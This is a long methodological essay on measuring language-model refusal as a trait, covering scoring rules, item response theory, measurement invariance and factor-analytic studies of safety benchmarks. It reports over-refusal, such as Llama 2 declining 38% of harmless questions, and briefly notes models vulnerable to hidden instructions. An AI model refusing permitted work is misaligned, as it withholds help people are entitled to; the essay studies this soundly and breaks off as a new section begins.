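# Is refusal a measurable trait of language models? Item response theory, measurement invariance and wording experiments

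## What it would mean to measure refusal as a trait

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, mainly to keep them from helping with crime, violence or self-harm. Researchers check the result with benchmarks, which consist of a fixed set of requests, a rule for labelling each response, and a score, often the percentage of requests that the model refused. Readers tend to take that percentage as a fact about the model, much as they take an exam mark as a fact about a pupil. Whether they are right to do so is a question about measurement, and most of the tools for answering it come from psychometrics, the discipline that builds and checks tests of human abilities and attitudes.

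A pair of prompts from OpenAI shows why refusal is hard to measure as a trait. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model of that year, for the electrical specifications of a circuit that ignites a small firework charge from a distance. One wording read like an engineering exercise, and o3 worked out the answer in full. The other opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 declined in a single sentence. The researchers note that both prompts ask for exactly the same information. They class the refused wording as more openly malicious, but that is open to dispute. In *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter public account, OpenAI observes that someone asking a similar question might be preparing a holiday display or building explosives.

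A benchmark would normally include only one of these prompts, as the item's canonical wording. o3 would be recorded as not refusing if the benchmark used the engineering version, and as refusing if it used the blunter one. Because this single pair was chosen to illustrate the problem, it can't show how often wording changes the result, but it does show that a refusal rate may depend on the benchmark writers' phrasing as well as the model's disposition. The scoring rule also affects the rate.

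### Scoring a refusal

A refusal is a response that declines a request in whole or in its essential part. The simplest way to label refusals automatically is to search for stock phrases. In *XSTest*, a test suite of 250 harmless and 200 harmful questions, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tried a rule that counted any response beginning with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or similar words as a refusal. The rule mislabelled a reply that began by expressing sympathy for the user's dead hamster. Phrase lists also miss refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked a list of 31 phrases against human labels for 200 responses. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language.

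Most recent work therefore uses a judge model, either a classifier trained for the task or a general language model given written instructions. The fine-tuned judge in the same comparison agreed with the human consensus about as well as the human annotators agreed with each other (a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of 0.80 against 0.81). In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the widely used classifier WildGuard matched human labels on 96.3% of the responses on which three annotators agreed, but on only 89.5% of all responses. The difference came from the roughly 11% of responses that divided the annotators, such as replies that state a limitation and then help in part. Better judges will not remove that disagreement, because it concerns what should count as a refusal.

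Röttger and colleagues used three labels to account for responses between compliance and refusal. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer. Full refusal includes responses that only suggest something else to do. Partial refusal is any mixture of the two, such as a reply that objects to "killing time" at an airport and then lists ways to pass the time there. The scores below are for one set of responses to the 250 harmless questions, from Meta's Llama 2 model with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

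| Scoring method | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 38% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 30.4% | 5.6% |
| Phrase matching | 48.4%, full and partial not separated | |

The refusal rate of these responses therefore ranges from 30.4% to 59.6%, depending on which of the three methods is used. The choice of method mattered less for comparing systems, since the most and least refusing of the tested systems were the same under all three.

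Other studies define refusal differently. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, count a response as a refusal if any sentence in it says that the assistant cannot or will not do what the user asked. The judge in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), modelled on the benchmark SORRY-Bench, counts a response as compliance if it fulfils any part of the request, even with warnings. A reply that says the assistant cannot help but then helps anyway is therefore a refusal under the first rule and compliance under the second. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) adds a label for unclear cases. It scores a disclaimer followed by instructions as compliance, and a response that offers only harmless alternatives as a refusal.

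Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, show how much can hang on this. They put 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each, and sorted the responses on a five-step ladder: 52.8% complied, 15.8% complied in part with hedges, 1.1% refused indirectly, 29.1% refused directly and 1.3% gave nothing usable. Counting only direct and indirect refusals gives a rate of 30.2%. Adding the partial and the unusable responses raises it to 47.3%, with not a word of the responses changed. (The paper's methods section defines the headline rate slightly differently, as direct refusals plus unusable responses, though the total barely moves.)

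Two outcomes close to refusal need their own labels. A model may decline because it does not know the answer, which *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) records separately as abstention. A model may also fail to help without refusing. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) points out that, because WildGuard classifies refusal and harm separately, a response that does not refuse has not necessarily complied.

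### Harmful requests, harmless requests and partial answers

A test of refusal needs both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything does as well on the harmful ones as a careful model, and a model that answers everything does well on the harmless ones. XSTest therefore pairs the two, setting "kill a person" beside "kill a Python process" (that is, stop a running program). Llama 2 with its original system prompt and GPT-4 fully refused nearly the same share of the harmful questions (99.5% and 97.5%), but Llama 2 also fully refused 38% of the harmless ones, compared with 6.4% for GPT-4. A small model from the French company Mistral, with no safety instructions, fully refused only 23.5% of the harmful questions and 0.8% of the harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues more generally that refusal frequency alone hardly distinguishes good calibration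 from safety achieved through excessive refusal.

Newer training has made the yes-or-no label harder to apply. Older safety training taught models which requests to answer and which to refuse. Yuan and colleagues describe safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 and which judges the response instead. The model learns three kinds of reply: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a reward r = h · s, where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the rules has s = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward because h is low. The reward therefore favours replies that follow the rules and still help the user.

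Scoring rules disagree on replies that withhold what was asked but offer an alternative. GPT-5, given the engineering version of the firework question, withheld the figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. Under XSTest's definitions, this is a full refusal because it only offers alternatives. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) grades how much of a request the response fulfils as none, alternative, partial or full, so it would grade the same reply as an alternative. When OpenAI's researchers compared two models that differed only in safety training, the safe-completion model was about as safe on malicious prompts as the refusal-trained one, but its safe replies scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness. A binary refusal rate could show a large drop or no change between the two models, depending on the scoring rule. *ALTSTEER*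 (2026) describes a growing line of training research that moves models from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, so comparisons of refusal rates between older and newer models need particular care.

### Construct, reliability and validity

A test's construct is the attribute its makers want to measure, as distinct from the score the test produces. When researchers cannot observe the attribute directly, they treat it as a latent trait and infer it from the pattern of responses to many items. An item here is one prompt together with its scoring rule.

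*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines the inference from item-by-item labels to the claim that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently. This inference assumes that one attribute produces the responses. The paper adopts the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's standard that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A refusal benchmark would therefore need something in the models that causes the refusals. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses a weaker standard. It defines a construct in a language model as a systematic pattern of responses, without claiming that a genuine psychological state lies behind it. That is enough to predict which requests a model will refuse, but not to explain why.

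Psychologists also distinguish lasting traits from temporary states, a distinction that is hard to apply to language models. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 fully refused 38% of harmless questions with its system prompt and 14% without it. Removing the prompt could have changed the state of one respondent, or it could have created a different respondent. A study has to choose between these interpretations before it can call refusal stable.

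Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across repetitions, occasions and scorers. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an answer on one run and a refusal on the next. The noise floor is how often the scored response changes when a researcher repeats an identical prompt. Setting the randomness to zero reduces this variation but does not always remove it. Röttger and colleagues still got slightly different responses from GPT-4 to the same prompts at that setting.

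A test is valid if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon that the benchmark targets. For refusal, that evidence would include prompts that cover the relevant range of harms (content validity) and scores that agree with other refusal tests (convergent validity), differ from scores on tests of something else, such as factual knowledge (discriminant validity), and predict behaviour with real users (predictive validity). As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) stresses, reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it, since a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should cover. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks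 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Among the articles that defined their target, nearly half used a contested definition, and the reviewers give harmlessness as one example.

### The two-parameter model

A plain refusal rate gives every item equal weight. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that treat each response as the joint product of the respondent and the item. Its standard form for yes-or-no data is the two-parameter logistic model. If 1 stands for a refusal, the probability that a model refuses an item is

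P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's refusal level, also called ability, strictness or safety robustness in the literature. The item's difficulty, b, is the level at which a model refuses the item half the time. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability of refusal rises around that level.

Take an item with a = 2 and b = 0.5. For a model at θ = 0 the formula gives σ(2 × (0 − 0.5)) = σ(−1), a refusal probability of 0.27. For a model at θ = 1 it gives σ(1), or 0.73. Changing the item's parameters changes how much the response tells us about the models:

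| Item | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| a = 2, b = 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The item in the middle row barely separates the models. The bottom item is useful only for comparing very strict models, because the others almost never refuse it. An item's information, a²P(1 − P), measures how well it separates models at a given θ and is highest where θ = b. At θ = 0.5, the top item's information is 1 and the middle item's is 0.0625.

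The same equation also covers harmless requests. Safety benchmarks usually score the desirable response as 1, which is a refusal for a harmful request and an answer for a harmless one. If a single refusal trait drives both, the probability of answering a harmless request is 1 − σ(a(θ − b)) = σ(−a(θ − b)), so the request's discrimination is negative. A model with a higher refusal level therefore scores better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones.

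Fitting software estimates θ for every language model, and a and b for every item, together from the whole table of responses. It usually assumes that θ follows a standard normal distribution, so zero is roughly the average of the tested models and one unit is roughly a standard deviation. A language model's refusal level is therefore relative to the others in the sample. The item response model also assumes that, once θ is fixed, the response to one item gives no further information about the response to another.

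Item response models are harder to fit to language models than to people because there are fewer test-takers. Human tests have thousands, whereas *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest such studies, tested 192 language models on 5,255 items. When the researchers fitted the two-parameter model separately to two halves of the language models, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Statistical priors that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%. Many of the language models are also related, so there are fewer than 192 independent respondents.

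The equation also takes the labels as given. Stewart and colleagues took theirs from the published results of HELM Safety, a suite of five safety benchmarks in which two judge models rated each response on a five-point scale. They counted a response as a pass only when both judges gave it the top mark. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, counted a 4 or a 5 out of 5 as safe. Graded versions of IRT keep the intermediate marks, but they require estimating more parameters from the same small pool of models, and both teams preferred the binary version.

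### Measurement invariance

Comparing two models by their refusal levels presupposes that the items work in the same way for both. Measurement invariance is the formal name for that condition. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take the definition from the psychometrician William Meredith:

F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ) for every response x, trait level θ and group g,

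where F is the cumulative distribution of the responses. Once we know the trait level, learning the group should tell us nothing more about how the respondent will answer. The group may be a developer's family of models or, by extension, a test condition such as the language of the prompt.

In practice researchers check weaker forms of invariance in steps, using a linear model in which the score on item i is Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢθ + εᵢ, with an intercept α, a loading λ for how strongly the item is linked to the trait, and noise ε. Configural invariance requires only that the same items belong to the same traits in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-unit difference in the trait has the same effect on the scores in every group. Scalar invariance, also called strong invariance, adds equal intercepts, and researchers need it to compare the average trait levels of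 two groups. In the two-parameter model, a(θ − b) = aθ − ab, so the discrimination a is a close counterpart of the loading and −ab of the intercept.

Suppose the item with a = 2 has b = 0.5 for one developer's models and b = 1.5 for another's. Two models at θ = 1, one from each developer, will refuse it with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the second will look laxer in the raw scores even though both have the same refusal level. Wording can have a similar effect. If refusal is a trait, the two firework prompts, which went to the same model, are two items with different difficulties. If the difference in difficulty is the same for all models, changing the wording shifts every score but keeps the models in the same order. If it varies between models, their order can depend on the wording.

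Researchers who skip the check may not notice that a test's scores don't reflect the traits it is meant to measure. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gave human personality questionnaires to three language models. The models tended to agree with statements of both extraversion and introversion, and their answers did not sort into the five personality factors found in human answers. The questionnaires still produced a complete personality profile for each model.

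Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single item, in which groups matched on the trait respond to the item differently. A test for DIF might compare how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with the same estimated refusal level respond to an item, regardless of which company's models refuse more overall.

In a split-ballot experiment, survey researchers randomly assign respondents different wordings of the same question and compare the answers. Researchers can give a language model every wording many times, which lets them compare the effect of the wording with how much the model's answers vary when the wording stays the same.

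### From educational testing to language models

IRT was developed in educational testing, where pupils often sit different versions of an exam and raw counts of correct answers are not comparable between versions. Allan Birnbaum set out the two-parameter model in 1968, and Frederic Lord's 1980 book applied the theory to practical testing problems. Machine-learning researchers began using it in the mid-2010s to study which items in a dataset separate good systems from poor ones. John Lalor and colleagues used it in 2016 to build evaluation scales for language processing, and in 2019 fitted it to responses from "artificial crowds" of machine-learning models instead of humans.

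Researchers next used item response models to shorten tests. Projects such as tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025) cut tests of general capability to between 1% and 3% of their items while largely preserving the results. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applied the approach to safety tests, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items can recover the score on several individual safety benchmarks. Shortening a test in this way does not show that it measures a trait, because a short test that reproduces the score of a long one also reproduces whatever mixture of attributes the long one measured. Several groups used item response models to study the more basic question of what refusal scores measure only in 2026, and their answers conflict.

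There are four views of refusal. It may be one trait, so that a model that declines one kind of harmful request generally declines the others, as Zhang, Patel and their co-authors conclude from tests in ten languages. It may be several traits added together in a single score, which is how Stewart and colleagues interpret the results of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. It may be a tendency with a proper range, so that a model can refuse too much as well as too little. Or a model may be reacting to an alarming word, whatever the request as a whole means, which Röttger and colleagues call "lexical overfitting".

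## The case that refusal is one trait

If refusal is one trait, a model that is strict about weapons should also tend to be strict about fraud, self-harm and hate speech, so one number would be enough to rank models by strictness. This is plausible because safety training usually covers many kinds of harm together, and a model could learn a general readiness to decline any request that looks harmful.

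A single refusal trait can produce different refusal rates across categories, because some prompts draw refusals more readily than others. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found wide differences within a single model in how often it failed to comply across 14 categories of harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 17% for defamation to 92% for violent crimes, and GPT-4o from 20% for specialised advice to 100% in several categories. A single trait fits less easily with categories that rank differently from model to model, and the category with the lowest rate did vary. But GPT-4o was tested on only 200 prompts, about 14 per category on average, so chance could account for some of the difference in ranking.

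General intelligence is the best-known precedent. Charles Spearman argued in 1904 that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others because of a common factor, g. Language models show a similar pattern on capability tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between every pair of six benchmarks. One component accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five of them, compared with the 40–60% that researchers typically attribute to g in people.

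Safety benchmarks contain some of the redundancy that a single trait would produce. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk, yet *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* ranked ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.91) using only six prompts per model, chosen separately for each. Six prompts could not do that if the 314 categories measured unrelated traits, though they might if the categories measured a few related ones. The same paper found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between θ and the raw safety score on six benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence because both numbers summarise the same responses. The researchers caution that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in other text.

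### From a response matrix to a factor

Factor analysis is the usual way to find out how many traits are needed to explain a set of responses. It starts from the response matrix, a table with a row for each respondent, a column for each item and the scored response in each cell. *Data*, a chapter of the 2026 textbook *AI Measurement Science* by Truong and Koyejo, treats what counts as a respondent as the key design decision. In a test of software agents, for example, the respondent is a model together with the program that runs it.

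The analyst then correlates the columns, or groups of columns such as all the prompts about weapons. A high correlation between weapons and fraud means models that refuse more requests about weapons also tend to refuse more about fraud.

The next step is to find the weighted combination of columns on which the respondents differ most. Its weights form an eigenvector v of the correlation table R, which means that Rv = λv. The eigenvalue λ measures how much of the variation lies along v, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of columns.

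Suppose there are three categories of harm, and refusal in any two of them has a correlation of 0.6. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, and its eigenvector weights the categories equally, so it is an overall refusal score. The other two eigenvalues are each 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The overall score therefore accounts for 73% of the variation, and the first eigenvalue is 5.5 times the second. If the categories were uncorrelated, all three eigenvalues would be 1, and the ratio of the first to the second would also be 1.

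Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, describes principal components analysis, which finds these directions, as purely algebraic. A factor model adds the assumption that scores come from a latent trait plus error, as in the linear model that researchers use to check invariance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the error term matters for language models because it can account for the effects of a benchmark's particular phrasing, whereas principal components analysis treats all the variation as shared.

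### The evidence from ten languages

The fullest case for a single trait comes from a Stanford study by Zhang, Patel, Truong and Koyejo, published in May 2026. They tested 61 model configurations on the 315 prompts of MultiJail, a set of mostly harmful requests in English and nine other languages, running each prompt ten times in each language. GPT-5.2 scored the resulting responses, about 1.9 million in total, for safety. The researchers then correlated the configurations' results across 18 categories of harm.

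The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure of sampling adequacy tests whether correlations suit factor analysis. It compares the correlation between each pair of categories with what remains after controlling for all the others. It approaches 1 when little remains, which happens when categories are correlated in groups rather than in isolated pairs. MultiJail scored 0.942 on this first check, which is very high. Despite its name, the measure does not show that the sample of models was adequate, and a dataset with two clear factors could score just as well.

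The eigenvalue ratio is more direct evidence of how many traits there are. It was 7.37 on MultiJail, well above the researchers' cut-off of 3, and they concluded that models refuse different types of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. On XSafety, a second multilingual dataset, the ratio was only 3.31.

A ratio of 3.31 is high enough under some rules of thumb but not others. *Analyzing the psychometric properties of the PHQ-9 using item response theory*, a study of a depression questionnaire, also uses a cut-off of 3. *Development of the Experiences of Sex Work Stigma Scale* requires at least 4 but notes that there is no definitive criterion. The ratio also rises with the number of categories. If every correlation is 0.6, the ratio is 5.5 for three categories and 28 for eighteen, so dividing harms into more categories makes a fixed cut-off easier to pass. XSafety may also score lower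 because some of its categories, such as goal hijacking, are methods of attack rather than kinds of harm.

### Reliability and prediction

When the researchers divided the data in half and estimated the refusal levels (θ) from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.995. This is strong evidence that θ reflects more than random variation in the models' responses, but much weaker evidence that θ is one trait. Each configuration gave about 31,500 responses, and an average over that many would be stable even if it combined several traits.

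Predicting individual responses is a harder test of a one-factor model than fitting a table of correlations. Hardy (2026), in *Refactor Analysis*, objects that researchers usually rely on the correlations, and proposes checking whether the model can reproduce the response matrix itself. Zhang, Patel and colleagues did something close to this by hiding part of their data and predicting it from the rest. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen safe response a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

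| Method of prediction | Random responses hidden | One language hidden | One developer's models hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRT model | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |
| Average for each prompt in each language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| Average for each model configuration | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |

The best evidence that refusal is one trait comes from predicting a model's responses in a hidden language. The model's refusal level in the other nine languages, combined with the difficulty of the prompts, predicted those responses much better than its average alone. But some of that gain must come from the prompts' difficulty. None of the simpler methods used a prompt's average across the other languages, so the comparison does not show how much the trait contributed.

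When the researchers hid all of one developer's models, a lookup table predicted the hidden responses better than the IRT model did, scoring 0.863 against 0.834. The table contained only the average for each prompt in each language, calculated from the other four developers' models. The researchers explain that hiding a whole family removes the responses needed to place its models on the refusal scale, and they conclude that the IRT model is useful here more for interpretation than for prediction. Their explanation is fair, but the table also did well on randomly hidden responses, and far better than the models' own averages, without using which model was answering. On this dataset, knowing the prompt and its language helps prediction more than knowing how strict the model is.

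The tests also don't compare an IRT model with one refusal level to an IRT model with several, which is the comparison that matters most for the number of traits. Beating a table of averages does not show that a model with one trait predicts better than a model with two or three.

### Weaknesses in the sample

The 61 configurations come from only 16 models. The researchers ran most of the models at four settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, and a related parameter. Counting each configuration as a separate respondent makes the sample look almost four times as large as it is. Ten of the 16 models come from Google and xAI.

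The researchers reply that the settings add some information. Agreement between different settings of one model, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.76, so changing the settings did alter individual judgements. But it hardly changed the refusal level: two settings of one model differed in θ by 0.044 on average, against 0.465 for settings of different models whose overall rates of unsafe answers were within one percentage point of each other. This supports the view that the refusal level belongs to the model, but it also confirms that the extra rows are near-copies. When the researchers refitted the IRT model with only one setting per model, no model moved more than one place in the ranking. This settles the worry about the ranking but not the one about the number of traits, since a blend of several traits could produce an equally stable order. Sixteen respondents are too few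 for a convincing factor analysis of 18 categories.

The study also covers only models that the researchers class as closed, and many are small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This restriction could make the first factor look either weaker or stronger. Adding models with no safety training would probably strengthen it, because they would answer almost everything and so score low in every category. The factor would then mainly separate trained models from untrained ones. A difference between groups may already be affecting the study's results. The eight non-reasoning configurations of xAI's Grok gave unsafe responses to 35.4% of the English prompts, compared with 10.0% for the eight reasoning configurations. A few configurations that often give unsafe responses in every category can raise all the correlations between categories, even if the remaining models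 differ in which harms they refuse.

Most responses were safe, with rates from 86.5% for child abuse to 97.8% for requests for personal information. The categories may therefore seem to move together only because nearly every model refuses nearly everything. The researchers report two further statistics to address this.

One of them, Yen's Q₃, is the correlation that remains between two items after the analyst subtracts what the IRT model predicts for each. If violence were a separate trait, prompts about violence would still be correlated after that subtraction. The average was 0.027 for prompts in the same category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories, both far below the usual warning level of 0.2. This is the most persuasive of the replies because it tests directly for extra traits, but an average over many pairs can hide a few categories whose prompts are still correlated.

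The other statistic, Kendall's W, was 0.465. It measures how far the configurations agree on which categories are hardest, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The researchers take this value as a sign that the models were not simply refusing everything. But if one trait drove all the responses and the categories separated models about equally well, the configurations should largely agree on the order of the categories. Rates this close together would produce some disagreement by chance, so 0.465 gives the one-trait view little support without refuting it.

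### What a dominant factor can show

A large first eigenvalue shows that refusals of different harms rise and fall together across models. Several correlated causes can produce this pattern, just as a single trait can. The table below gives the eigenvalues for three imaginary datasets, each with 18 categories of harm. Categories that depend on the same trait correlate at 0.7. In the datasets with two traits, nine categories depend on each trait.

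| Source of the responses | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait | 12.9 | 0.3 | 43 |
| Two traits with a correlation of 0.785 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| Two unrelated traits | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1 |

The correlation of 0.785 is Stewart and colleagues' estimate of the relationship between refusing HarmBench's direct requests and refusing its requests embedded in longer scenarios. Two traits with this correlation give a ratio of 7.0, near the 7.37 that Zhang, Patel and colleagues found on MultiJail. Real data are noisier than this example, and noise would lower the one-trait ratio from 43, so the MultiJail result is compatible with either one trait or two. Comparing the eigenvalues with those of random data is a stricter check than a fixed ratio. When Stewart and colleagues did this for HarmBench, several eigenvalues after the first were larger than expected by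 chance.

A dominant factor does not require a common cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about intelligence in 1916, and it also applies to refusal. Suppose safety training consists of 1,000 unrelated lessons, which models learn to varying degrees, and refusal in each category of harm depends on a random 700 of them. Any two categories will share about 490 lessons, so their correlation will be about 490/700 = 0.7. The eigenvalues will then be close to those in the first row of the table, even though there is no general tendency to refuse.

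Truong and Koyejo, two of the Stanford study's researchers, write in their textbook that substantively different causal structures can imply the same observed responses, so researchers cannot infer validity from the data. They also describe network models, in which the items influence one another directly without any shared trait. These models can be almost impossible to distinguish from latent-trait models by observation.

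Even when a factor reflects a common cause, its name may misidentify that cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns that factors extracted from capability benchmarks are often proxies for model size. A first factor in refusal data could similarly reflect how much safety training a developer gave its models, or how recently it released them. Either would be enough to predict which models refuse more. Zhang, Patel and colleagues conclude that the models have a shared mechanism, but to show this, researchers would have to change something inside a model and see whether its refusals of different harms change together. Work on a single "refusal direction" aims to do this.

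## The case that refusal is several traits

If refusal is several traits, two models with the same refusal rate can refuse different things, and a developer can strengthen one kind of refusal without changing the others. The traits could still be closely correlated across models, but to support this view, researchers need evidence of more than one trait within refusal itself. Differences between safety benchmarks aren't enough, because some benchmarks test behaviour that has little to do with refusing.

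### Eight safety benchmarks

The broadest evidence comes from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (August 2026), who ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models, from one-billion-parameter models to commercial systems such as GPT and Claude. They took one response per prompt, with randomness set to zero. Their factor analysis included only the 134 models that had a valid score on every item.

The researchers first fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight trait levels. They then looked for factors behind the correlations among the eight levels. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

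The researchers settled on three factors, though not every test supported that number. The comparative fit index measures how well the factors reproduce the correlations, and the conventional minimum is 0.95. It was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. Parallel analysis, which compares the results with those from random data, also supported three factors in the version that matched the researchers' own method, but a variant based on principal components supported only two. The researchers are confident that there are at least two traits, but say they can't cleanly decide between two and three.

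| Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned judge model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Judge model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
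| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling contextual harm in health requests | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Automatic similarity score | Truthfulness |

Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. That is a good reason not to average all eight benchmarks into one safety score, but it is weak evidence that refusal is several traits, because TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, not whether they refuse. The 47% figure is weak evidence too, because one factor would explain only a modest share of the variance across these eight benchmarks even if refusal were a single trait.

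The results for refusal strictness favour the one-trait view. Models' levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated with OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77, as expected if refusal is a single trait. With OR-Bench-Hard reversed, the average correlation among the three is 0.78, so one dimension accounts for at least 85% of their variation. Reversing it also makes a combined score easier to estimate. Twenty-five well-chosen items recovered the models' order on the combined score with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 when the researchers averaged the three without reversing OR-Bench-Hard.

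Do-Not-Answer is harder to reconcile with the one-trait view. It is meant to test refusal of harmful requests, but the factor analysis grouped it with TruthfulQA instead of the other refusal benchmarks. Refusing its requests may be a different behaviour, or its classifier may give high scores for something besides refusal. The factor analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

The contextual harm factor is the most likely candidate for a second refusal trait. Its correlation with refusal strictness was 0.65, so the two are related but far from identical. But AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks in the study that use phrase matching. A model that declines politely, without a stock phrase, could therefore score lower on these two benchmarks and no others. Scores on the two benchmarks would then be correlated even if refusal were one trait. The factor's name also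 fits AdvBench poorly, since the researchers list it as an ordinary test of harm refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names only summarise which benchmarks went together and need more validation. Rescoring both benchmarks with a judge model would show whether the factor still appears.

### An IRT model with several traits

Fitting each benchmark separately assumes that each one measures a single trait. Multidimensional IRT drops that assumption by giving every respondent a level on each of several traits. A reading test, to take an example from Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, might draw on vocabulary, sentence processing and comprehension of whole passages. With two traits, the probability of passing an item is

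P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d),

where a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two traits and d is an intercept that makes the item easier or harder. If a₂ is zero, this is the ordinary two-parameter model with d = −ab.

Suppose refusing a direct request depends only on θ₁, and refusing a request embedded in a longer scenario depends only on θ₂, each with a discrimination of 2 and an intercept of 0. Language model A has θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, and language model B has θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 1. A refuses direct requests with a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 and scenario requests with a probability of σ(−2) = 0.12, while B does the opposite. On a test with equal numbers of each type of request, A and B have the same expected refusal rate. A one-trait IRT model would give both a trait level near zero and predict a refusal probability of about 0.5 for every request.

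Held-out log-loss measures how much such a simplification worsens predictions. Researchers hide some of the responses, fit the IRT model to the rest, and average −ln p over the hidden ones, where p is the probability the IRT model gave to the language model's actual response. A lower loss means better predictions. If A refuses a hidden direct request, the loss for that response is −ln 0.88 = 0.13 with two traits and −ln 0.5 = 0.69 with one. An extra trait that only fits noise should not reduce the loss, because the noise in the hidden responses is different.

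Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a similar test to check their two-stage analysis. They fitted models with one to four traits directly to 5,055 items and predicted the responses of language models left out of the fitting. The log-likelihood, which rises as predictions improve, increased by 14,718 with a second trait, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, was best with two traits. These results are strong evidence against a single trait behind all eight benchmarks. They don't resolve the concern about phrase matching, because both analyses used the same labels.

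### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether a single benchmark of harmful requests measures one trait. They began with four sets of prompts in HELM Safety, but models passed three of them 92% to 94% of the time, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. After removing two items, they had 398 items and 81 models.

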